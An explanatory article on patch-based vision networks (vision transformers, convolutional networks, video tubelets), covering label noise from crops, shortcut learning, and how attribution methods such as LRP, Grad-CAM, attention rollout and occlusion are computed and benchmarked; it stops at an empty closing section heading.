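# What patch-based neural networks learn from video and image data

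## What is a patch-based network, and what can go wrong in training one?

A patch-based neural network is a computer vision system that processes an image or video in pieces. A patch is a small region of an image that the network handles as a unit. The equivalent in time is a clip, a short run of frames from a longer video. These networks label photographs, recognise sports in video and classify tumours on microscope slides. Most of them learn from labelled examples. The network computes a score for each possible label, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label. Many training problems arise because the labels usually describe the whole photograph, video or slide, while the network works on parts of it.

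### Crops, small receptive fields and tokens

"Patch-based" covers three designs that are easy to run together.

Some networks are patch-based only in that they train on random crops from photographs or short clips from videos. In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) trained on 16-frame clips from ten-second videos. They kept every fourth frame, so each clip spans about 64 frames of the original. At test time they ran the network on five clips from each video, using three crops of each clip.

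Other networks are still limited to small regions after training. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it, and the designers of these networks keep it small on purpose. *Patch-based Convolutional Neural Network for Whole Slide Tissue Image Classification* (Hou, Samaras and colleagues, 2015) describes a system like this for microscope slides. One network classified squares of 400 by 400 pixels separately, and a second, simpler model combined the outputs into a label for the slide.

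Finally, a vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. The tokens then exchange information, so the receptive field covers the entire image (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*). Cutting the image into patches therefore doesn't limit which parts the network can combine later. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, call this design the de facto standard for image recognition. One network can belong to more than one group. VideoMAE, for example, samples clips and then cuts each clip into tokens.

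### Convolution and attention

How far information travels inside a network depends on the operation its layers perform. A convolutional network slides a small filter, such as a 3 by 3 grid of weights, across the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to these sums. With 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit in the first layer depends on a region 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second on 5, and a unit in the third on 7. Designers can make this region grow faster by skipping positions or merging neighbouring values, but the network still combines information from distant parts of the image only in its deeper layers.

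Attention lets a patch in the far corner contribute as much as a neighbour from the first layer on. From each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which gives one number per token, and rescales these numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The weights therefore depend on what the patches contain. The token's update is the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the rescaling step. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, stress that their network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas every convolutional layer has a notion of neighbourhood built in.

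### Counting tokens

An image of H by W pixels divides into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. A common input is 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, which gives 14 patches along each side and 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a token. The network adds a vector to each token to encode the patch's position, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front. The class token starts with no image content and gathers information from the other tokens through attention. A final classifier predicts the image's label from this token.

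*DINOv3* (2025) describes image models that still use 16-pixel patches, turning a 512 by 512 pixel input into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch tokens.

For video, the patches are blocks in space and time, which *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) calls tubelets. A common size is 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, so a clip of T frames, each H by W pixels, gives T/2 × H/16 × W/16 tokens. Sixteen frames at 224 by 224 pixels give 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 video tokens, the number in *AV-JEPA* (2026). The 32-frame clips in *JEPAhead* (2026) give 3,136.

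Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. The single image needs 196² = 38,416 comparisons per layer. The 16-frame clip has eight times as many tokens and needs 64 times as many comparisons, about 2.5 million. Arnab and colleagues reduced this number by applying attention first within each time step and then across time. Designs still vary. The video encoder in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) applies attention jointly to 9,216 blocks of a 32-frame clip, while the open video-language models in the same comparison encode each frame or pair of frames separately. Those models can compare distant moments only later, in the language model.

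### Why cut at all

Patches are appealing largely because they reduce the number of comparisons between tokens. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image were its own token, one layer would need about 2.5 billion comparisons.

Convolutional networks avoid that problem but run into memory limits. The slides that Hou and colleagues worked with typically measure 100,000 by 50,000 pixels, or five billion in total. They could not train a network on whole slides directly, and shrinking the slides would have destroyed the cell-level detail that distinguishes one tumour from another. So they took about 1,000 patches per slide at each of two magnifications, which also turned each labelled slide into a thousand or more training examples. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, a study of a sports-video network, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) give another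 reason to use patches: smaller inputs need less computation per training step, so the network can go through more steps. Random crops are standard even for photographs that easily fit in memory, because the added variety improves accuracy.

### The label of the whole on every piece

Sampled pieces need labels but usually don't have their own. An easy solution is to give each piece the label of the whole. This assumes that the information behind the label is local, meaning that every crop or clip contains it. Anders and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in practice, because an action may happen only at certain moments of a video, or the evidence may lie in how distant moments relate.

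The assumption that each patch shares its image's label roughly holds for railway track. Hou and colleagues tested their method on 939 photographs of rail surfaces, each with a severity grade from 0 to 7. The defects are small and scattered over the whole picture, so most patches of 64 by 64 pixels should contain some evidence of the grade. The method can discard patches that seem uninformative and retrain on the rest. If many of the inherited labels had been badly wrong, discarding patches should have improved accuracy a lot. Instead, it changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, up or down depending on how the researchers combined the patches. The best patch-based version reached 83.0%, against 77.0% for a network that worked on regions of 400 by 400 pixels. Simple voting among patches reached only 69.5%, so a single patch seems to contain only part of the information about the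 grade.

Photographs of objects fit the assumption less well. ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and training usually uses random crops that cover 8% to 100% of the picture. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, drew 100 such crops from each of 50,000 photographs and compared them with boxes around the labelled objects. Eight per cent of the crops missed the box completely, and only 23.5% had an overlap score above one half. The score is the area the crop and box share divided by the area they cover together. The 23.5% figure probably overstates the problem, since a large crop containing a small but complete object also scores low.

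If a photograph is labelled "ox", a crop that misses the ox may well show a barn, which is another ImageNet class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues re-annotated the ImageNet validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that a third of them have more than one valid label. About 12% of the original labels were wrong even for the whole picture.

On ImageNet the damage to accuracy is modest. Yun and colleagues used a stronger network to label images region by region. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, rose from 77.5% to 78.4% when each crop got its own single label, and to 78.9% when a crop could have several. Single machine-made labels for whole pictures brought no gain, so the better labeller alone does not explain the improvement.

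Wrong labels affect which features a network learns, as well as its accuracy. Yun and colleagues consider a case in which the same content appears in training equally often with label A and label B. The usual loss is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the share of cases in which label k accompanies that content and pₖ is the network's output for k. This loss is smallest when p equals q, so the best output is one half for each label. The same reasoning applies to a crop that shows only grass but inherits the label "cow" from its photograph. If grass crops come from cow photographs more often than from others, the loss is lowest when grass raises the score for "cow", so the inherited labels lead even a correctly optimised network to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

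Multiple instance learning drops the assumption that every piece has the label of the whole. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) defines the training data as bags of instances, for example slides made up of patches. Each instance k has an unknown label yₖ of 0 or 1. Only the bag's label is available, Y = maxₖ yₖ, which is 1 if at least one instance is positive and 0 otherwise. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) lists giving every instance the bag's label and pooling the results as the straightforward solution. The more popular approach combines the features of all instances into one vector and classifies that. The rule that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance can also fail. Some mixed brain tumours contain separate regions of two other tumour types, so the slide's correct label may not apply to any single patch.

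### Right for the wrong reason

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The stock example is recognizing a cow by the grass around it. Standard benchmarks can miss shortcuts because researchers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental regularity in the training set also appears in the test set. The regularity can break under a distribution shift, which is a change in the process that produces the data, such as a new hospital or a different camera.

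Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training data equally well, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test with the original layout and sizes could have distinguished these three rules. The network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. The researchers add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the shortcuts a network can learn depend partly on how it divides up its input.

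A shortcut can fit inside one small patch. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations by the intended task. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to that task, and a model that relies on one has taken a shortcut. Water behind a waterbird is spurious if the task is to identify the bird, but relevant if the task is to name the habitat. The correlation may exist in the world, as with the water, or come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures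 carry a photographer's signature. Under the narrower definition, a spurious clue predicts the label in the training data and fails when conditions change. Only the task-based definition covers an irrelevant clue that keeps working wherever anyone tries it, but the narrower one has the advantage that an experiment can check whether a clue meets it.

A model that relies on an incidental cue is also called a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on 9,963 photographs, and found this weakness in the older model. Both models had excellent test accuracy,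 but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. An attribution method, which scores how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, placed most of the older model's evidence for "horse" on that tag. When the tag was cut out, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's barely changed. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These edits are more convincing than the attribution scores because they test the model's dependence on the tag directly.

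### Where, what, and whether it lasts

That experiment established three things that are easy to confuse: where in the input the evidence lay, what feature the model used there, and whether the feature would still work on new data. Most studies establish only one or two. A heatmap, which draws the attribution scores as a picture, may highlight a cat's body without showing whether the network used the animal's outline or the texture of its fur. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant even though the evidence they use may lie on the cat.

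Evidence outside the object can be useful. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier also recognised some horse pictures by wooden hurdles and other things associated with riding. Hurdles would probably still work as a clue at a show-jumping ground, but not in an open field. Finding out how much the classifier depends on them requires testing it on pictures of horses without hurdles, and on pictures of hurdles alone.

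## How can one tell which patches a prediction relied on?

The researchers settled whether the classifier depended on the source tag in a horse picture by cutting the tag out, but they first needed a reason to suspect it. They got one from an attribution method, which scores how much each patch contributed to a prediction. A patch's contribution could mean the effect of removing it, the effect of changing it slightly, or its share of the final score. These three measures differ even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

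### Three patches and one score

Suppose the last step of a network computes a label's score by adding up evidence from three patches. The patches' activations (the values the network has computed for them) are 2, 1 and 1, and their weights are 1, 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3.

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
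| Positive-weight rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Squared gradients | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Occlusion measures how the score would change if a patch were missing. It blanks out one patch at a time, here by setting it to zero, and records how far the score falls. Blanking out patch 1 lowers the score from 3 to 1, so patch 1 gets a value of 2. Patch 3 gets −1 because the score rises to 4 without it.

The positive-weight rule divides the score among the patches that raised it. Patches 1 and 2 each contributed 2, so each gets half of the total score of 3. Patch 3 gets nothing, so the heatmap doesn't show that it counted against the label.

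Squared gradients, S = (∂f/∂x)², measure how sensitive the score f is to a small change in an input x. In this example the gradient is the weight, so S is four times as large for patch 2 as for patch 1, even though both added the same amount to the score. Patch 1 would still get S = 1 if its activation were zero and it had contributed nothing. Anders and colleagues note that the values of S add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they break down how the function varies rather than the value it produced.

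### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) repeats this kind of division at every layer. It starts from the score of one label and works backwards to the pixels. Each unit passes down as much relevance as it received, so the total stays equal to the score. This property is called conservation. In the hidden layers, Anders and colleagues used the positive-weight rule:

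Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺] Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j in the layer above, and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Where the network pools neighbouring values into one, each value receives relevance in proportion to its activation. Functions that act on one value at a time pass relevance through unchanged, a convention that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule.

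A heatmap can still be wrong even if it satisfies conservation, meaning that its values add up to the network's score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could spread the score evenly over all pixels or put all of it on the first pixel. Both maps would be useless, even though they conserve the score and contain no negative values.

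Their own justification for the rules compares the input with a root point, a similar input x̃ for which the score is zero. For a picture of a building, a good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out. A first-order Taylor expansion around x̃ then gives each pixel p the relevance

Rₚ = (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) × (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

The result depends on which root point one picks, and in the three-patch example this is the only difference between the positive-weight rule and the squared gradients. Shrinking patches 1 and 2 to a quarter of their values gives a root point with activations 0.5, 0.25 and 1, where the score is zero. The differences from the original are 1.5, 0.75 and 0. Multiplying these by the weights gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the same result as the positive-weight rule. The nearest root point has activations 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which gives relevances of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. These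 are the squared gradients, halved so that they add up to 3.

Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition instead uses a simple formula to find a separate one for each neuron, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The pixel layer has its own rule, because zero has no special meaning for a pixel. Relevance there is proportional to

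aᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values and w⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. A pixel with a positive weight gets credit for being brighter than the minimum, and one with a negative weight for being darker than the maximum. If the three activations were pixel values on a scale from 0 to 4, the contributions would be 2, 2 and 3. Patch 3 would get the most relevance, 1.29 out of 3, because its darkness kept the score from being lower.

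Many LRP implementations use a compromise called the γ-rule, which replaces w with w + γw⁺. With γ = 0, the example gives 2, 2 and −1, the same as occlusion. With γ = 0.25, which *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) uses for most layers, it gives 1.875, 1.875 and −0.75. As γ becomes very large, the results approach those of the positive-weight rule. The theory doesn't determine γ, so two "LRP heatmaps" of the same prediction can differ in how much counter-evidence they show.

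### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps near the end of a network. A feature map Aᵏ is the grid of values that one filter produces across the image. For a label with score F, the method first averages the gradient over all Z positions of each map, then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Averaging the gradients suits convolutional networks whose classifier averages each map over all positions, because every position then has the same weight. If the three patches were positions in one feature map, the average gradient would be 2/3. Grad-CAM would then give 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, so patch 3 would look like evidence for the label even though it lowers the score.

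Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. The final grid is commonly 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, traced the square blocks in many Grad-CAM pictures to the enlargement of this grid to the size of the image. Grad-CAM therefore suits questions about regions, but it can't separate two small patches that fall in the same cell.

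### Following attention through a transformer

Attention rollout multiplies a vision transformer's attention weights across layers. If A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, then

R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its earlier content. The class token's row of the final matrix contains a score for each patch. With a single layer, a patch that received 0.6 of the class token's attention would score 0.3.

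Rollout measures how much of each patch could have reached the class token, if each token still describes its own patch in the deep layers, which isn't guaranteed. It doesn't use the value vectors or the classifier's weights, so it produces the same map for "cow" as for "barn" and can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, add the missing information in a method called BiCAM. For each head and layer they compute

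(V · w_c) ⊙ α

where V holds the patches' values, w_c is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the class token's output, α is the class token's attention to the patches, and ⊙ multiplies patch by patch. They sum this over heads and over the last two thirds of the layers, and they keep the negative values. On a picture with an elephant and a zebra, asking about "tusker" gives positive scores on the elephant and negative ones on the zebra, and asking about "zebra" reverses the pattern.

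LRP needs extra rules here because an attention layer multiplies two things that both depend on the image: O = AV. AttnLRP, the best-known extension, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights A and half to the values V. The half on A continues back through the softmax, using a linear approximation. If Z = QKᵀ/√d are the numbers before the softmax, then

R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ Σₖ (∂Aᵢₖ/∂Zᵢⱼ) × R(Aᵢₖ)/Aᵢₖ

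and this relevance splits equally again between queries and keys. AttnLRP can therefore credit a patch for attracting attention as well as for what it contributed once attended to.

The linear approximation has a constant term that belongs to no token, and relevance can be lost to it. In an ablation for the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues found that the AttnLRP treatment kept only 0.29 of the relevance. They prefer to hold the attention weights A fixed and send all the relevance through the values V, which kept 0.82 but localised objects less well on a standard vision transformer. The resulting map shows which content the network used, given the attention weights, but not what determined those weights.

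Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, make a similar choice for a different reason. They write a layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear map that depends on the input and B is a constant. The layer's gradient has two parts, L(X) and a term for how L changes with X. They discard the second because it can turn tiny input changes into large changes in the heatmap. The remaining part still shows a grid pattern from cutting the image into patches, so they compute maps for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotate each map back, and average them.

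AttnLRP has no published rules for some steps in newer transformers, such as Swin, which computes attention only within local windows and merges neighbouring patches. Nishankar and colleagues used ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The relevance in the image should have added up to the score, but it added up to 3.08 times the score on Swin and to zero on four other networks. The zeros come from normalisation layers. If scaling a layer's input leaves its output unchanged, the inputs multiplied by their gradients must sum to zero.

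HiLRP supplies a rule for each of four basic operations that can be combined to build most current attention designs. Its totals on the same five networks ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the score. That is an improvement on zero, but a HiLRP heatmap is still not a complete breakdown of the prediction, because it leaves out at least 0.23 of the score. LRP results for transformers from different papers may also not be comparable, because early implementations applied the rules only inside attention and skipped the blocks that process each token separately, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes.

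### Removing patches

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. One slides a grey or black square across the image and records how much the label's score drops at each position. RISE, a variant, hides many random parts at once. With N random masks Mᵢ, its heatmap is

(1 / (N·E[M])) Σᵢ F(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

so a pixel scores highly if the network tends to give a high score when that pixel is visible. Another variant, LIME, switches regions on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results.

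Removing one patch at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose the score is the larger of two patch activations, and both are 1. Hiding either patch leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion assigns both an importance of zero, even though hiding both would destroy the prediction. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that reveal this redundancy. The sufficiency of a set of regions S is the score when only S is visible, and its necessity is one minus the score when only S is hidden. In the example, each patch has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Gu and colleagues also note that the best set of, say, five regions need not be the top five of any ranking, since some regions matter only in combination, so they search for such sets directly.

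The result of occlusion also depends on the value that replaces the removed patch. If a blank patch in the three-patch example had the value 1 instead of 0, occlusion would give 1, 0 and 0, because patches 2 and 3 already have the value 1 and replacing them would change nothing.

### How to test a heatmap

Nobody has a list of the patches a network really used, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly.

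Deletion and insertion curves are the most common test of faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap matches what the network used. For deletion, one removes pixels or patches from the highest-scoring down and tracks the probability P of the predicted label c:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top fraction q) dq

Deletion removes the highest-scoring parts of an image first and measures the area under the curve of the model's predicted probability. A low area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a high area is good. Su and Luo run deletion twice, once starting from the most important patch and once from the least important, and subtract the first area from the second. A random ranking should then score about zero, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

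Localisation scores measure whether the heatmap falls on the labelled object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside a box around the object. Objects in ImageNet are large and central, so this is an easy test. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, a random point landed in the box 61% of the time. The HiLRP study also tested a fixed central blob, identical for every image, and it scored higher than every real method on two other common localisation measures.

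A more serious problem is that localisation scores measure how well a heatmap matches the region that people identify as the object, even if the network relied on something else. A faithful heatmap for the horse classifier would highlight the source tag and therefore score poorly. Localisation scores are most useful when there is independent reason to think that the network relied on the object.

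A simpler check is to replace the learned weights with random ones, which should change the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, it reflects only the image or the network's layout, not what the network learned. HiLRP passed this randomisation check, and Anders and colleagues used an untrained network as a control for their video heatmaps. A method can pass and still highlight patches that the prediction didn't rely on.

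One can also check that the map changes with the image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that Grad-CAM failed this check for a convolutional network that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. The heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. The network had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, so it must have been using something other than that corner.

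### A masked image may be a new kind of image

Occlusion and deletion curves both assume that hiding a patch only removes information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this can be badly wrong. When they blacked out half of the 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, and the network's training data had no such photographs of anything else.

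By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original content. ResNet-50 also changed its answer rapidly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, even though losing those patches should have had little effect.

Filling removed regions with a colour undermines both the explanation and its test. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different filler colours, and for ResNet-50 the top regions agreed across colours hardly more than random regions would. They then removed the regions ranked highest by each of four sources: the network's own explanation, an explanation from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanation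 from a random ranking.

Vision transformers avoid this problem because they operate on a set of tokens and don't need a complete grid. One can delete the tokens of the hidden patches, and the remaining tokens keep their position information. A small vision transformer mostly kept its predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction changed, it changed to a related class. The deletion test also worked. The network's own explanation had the largest effect, the copy's had the second largest, and the random and ResNet explanations had little effect.

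For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues found that retraining with half of the patches blacked out at random largely removes the problem. But retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use other patches because the ones it would otherwise have relied on were often missing. It therefore may not show which patches an already deployed classifier relies on.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

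Most of the evidence on which attribution methods work comes from convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether it carries over to other architectures by running 13 methods on eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. The networks included ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, Swin, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax in attention with a linear formula that requires less computation.

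Here are some of their pointing-game results. A random point scores 0.61. Plain gradients are the absolute values of the gradient, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
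| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradients | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |

Grad-CAM++ is nearly perfect on ResNet-50 and worse than chance on ViT-B/16. Across all pairs of networks, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Knowing which method works best on a convolutional network is therefore little help in choosing one for a transformer.

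The researchers have a convincing explanation for the noise in Grad-CAM++. Its weights are fractions with higher-order derivatives in the denominator. When every token can attend to every other, the terms in the denominator can nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero amplifies noise. In Swin, where attention stays inside small windows, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ gave almost identical results.

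It is less clear why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper, which shares several authors and most of its baseline results with the benchmark paper, attributes the failure to the lack of a final feature map. But the benchmark researchers checked and found a 7 by 7 map. They attribute the failure to the map's flatness, because its activations varied about half as much across positions as Swin's. They measured this on only 20 images, but their explanation, unlike the HiLRP paper's, is consistent with the network having a final feature map.

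High scores in the table mean less than they appear to. For the gradient and Grad-CAM methods, the benchmark also measured the share of each heatmap's total that falls inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. None of these methods scored above 0.60, and Grad-CAM, which has a perfect 1.00 on Swin in the table, scored only 0.51 there. On this measure, VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. But its heatmaps on Swin were very unstable under small changes to the image.

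The attribution methods did poorly on Faithfulness Correlation, the standard measure of faithfulness. It alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's output changes more for sets with higher attribution. Every method scored between −0.072 and 0.085 on every network, while the spread between individual images was about 0.23. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

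In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of modern transformers to masking. That can't fully explain the result, because ResNet-50 also scored near zero, and Jain and colleagues had found it far from robust. The test settings are probably part of the problem. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, and there were only 20 sets per image. The benchmark paper itself limits its conclusion to this configuration.

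As an alternative, the HiLRP study compares heatmaps with Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding it to the image, over all possible orders of adding the regions. In the example with two equally good patches, each gets one half, which seems fairer than occlusion's zero. On Swin, the rank correlation with estimated Shapley values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within the noise. On EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The comparison used only 50 images. Computing Shapley values also requires images with missing regions, so the problem Jain and colleagues found could affect the Shapley values too.

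### Is attention rollout faithful?

Attention rollout is popular because it takes little compute and seems to show the network's own reasoning. Three comparisons from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does, and at first they appear to conflict.

Jia, Zhao and Li's study of wafers reported a favourable result for rollout. A small vision transformer with rollout had a deletion score of 0.21 (lower is better), against 0.43 to 0.53 for Swin and two convolutional networks with Grad-CAM. But the study ran the methods on different networks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the network. When Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four networks, the scores fell to between 0.09 and 0.13. RISE therefore beat rollout on the transformer, and the four networks were about equally easy to explain.

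The advantage also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The main experiment set them to zero, a natural choice for wafer maps because zero means "background". Blurring them instead raised rollout's score to 0.69, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM did best, at 0.56. Blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which would give a precise heatmap a worse score. On photographs of industrial products, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings, 0.77, but the best overlap with the true defects, so a heatmap can locate defects well without faithfully showing what the network relied on.

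Su and Luo made a cleaner comparison by testing several methods on the same ViT-B/16, removing all 196 patches one by one. On ImageNet, the gap between the two deletion orders was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for an LRP variant that uses attention gradients, 0.37 for AGCAM (which also combines attention with gradients), and 0.38 for BiCAM. Rollout fell much further behind on photographs with several kinds of object, as one would expect from a method that produces the same map for every label. Its gap was 0.15 on one dataset, against 0.40 to 0.46 for the other methods, and 0.18 on another, against 0.40 to 0.44.

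In the August benchmark, rollout on ViT-B/16 was the most stable of all methods under small image changes, but it pointed at the object barely more often than chance. A nearly uniform heatmap would also be stable and perform near chance, so rollout's stability is weak evidence in its favour. Rollout also came last of 13 methods on a second faithfulness measure, though that measure separated the methods only weakly.

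These results suggest that rollout is a poor guide to why a transformer chose a particular label. The evidence for its replacements is weaker. Su and Luo masked patches with zeros instead of dropping tokens, and they developed BiCAM themselves. A different softmax setting would have raised BiCAM's faithfulness on one dataset from 0.46 to 0.49 but nearly halved its overlap with the objects, so the two measures can conflict.

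Wróbel and colleagues likewise report that DAVE beats AttnLRP on a grid version of the pointing game, by 60% to 58% on ViT-B and by 66% to 54% on a newer model. They didn't include rollout in the comparison. Their deletion test removes the least important pixels first, so it mainly shows that DAVE can identify pixels that don't matter.

### Choosing a method

For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is a reasonable method to try first. In the August benchmark, it took about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 seconds for occlusion. LRP is better for showing how the evidence is divided among regions or video frames, because its scores add up to the prediction and can be summed over any region. The positive-weight rule hides evidence against a label, so finding that evidence requires a small γ or a method with signed scores.

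For a standard vision transformer, BiCAM, AttnLRP and DAVE are all better than rollout at explaining a particular label, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one of them. Rollout is still useful for the narrower question of which patches had a route to the class token. Grad-CAM gives a rough location on Swin and similar designs but not on EfficientViT, where HiLRP or SmoothGrad is safer. Plain gradients are useful for measuring sensitivity, such as finding which pixels an attacker could exploit with tiny changes, but they are a bad measure of how much evidence a patch supplied.

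To confirm that a prediction depended on a patch, one still has to change the input and check whether the prediction changes. The best way to do this depends on the network. With a standard vision transformer, one can drop the patch's tokens. With a convolutional network, it's worth covering the patch with at least two different fillers, and hiding an equally large irrelevant region as a control. Where possible, an edit that leaves a realistic picture is better still. Pasting the source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari was such an edit, because the classifier's training data included photographs with tags in the corner.

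## What does a video network trained on short clips look at?

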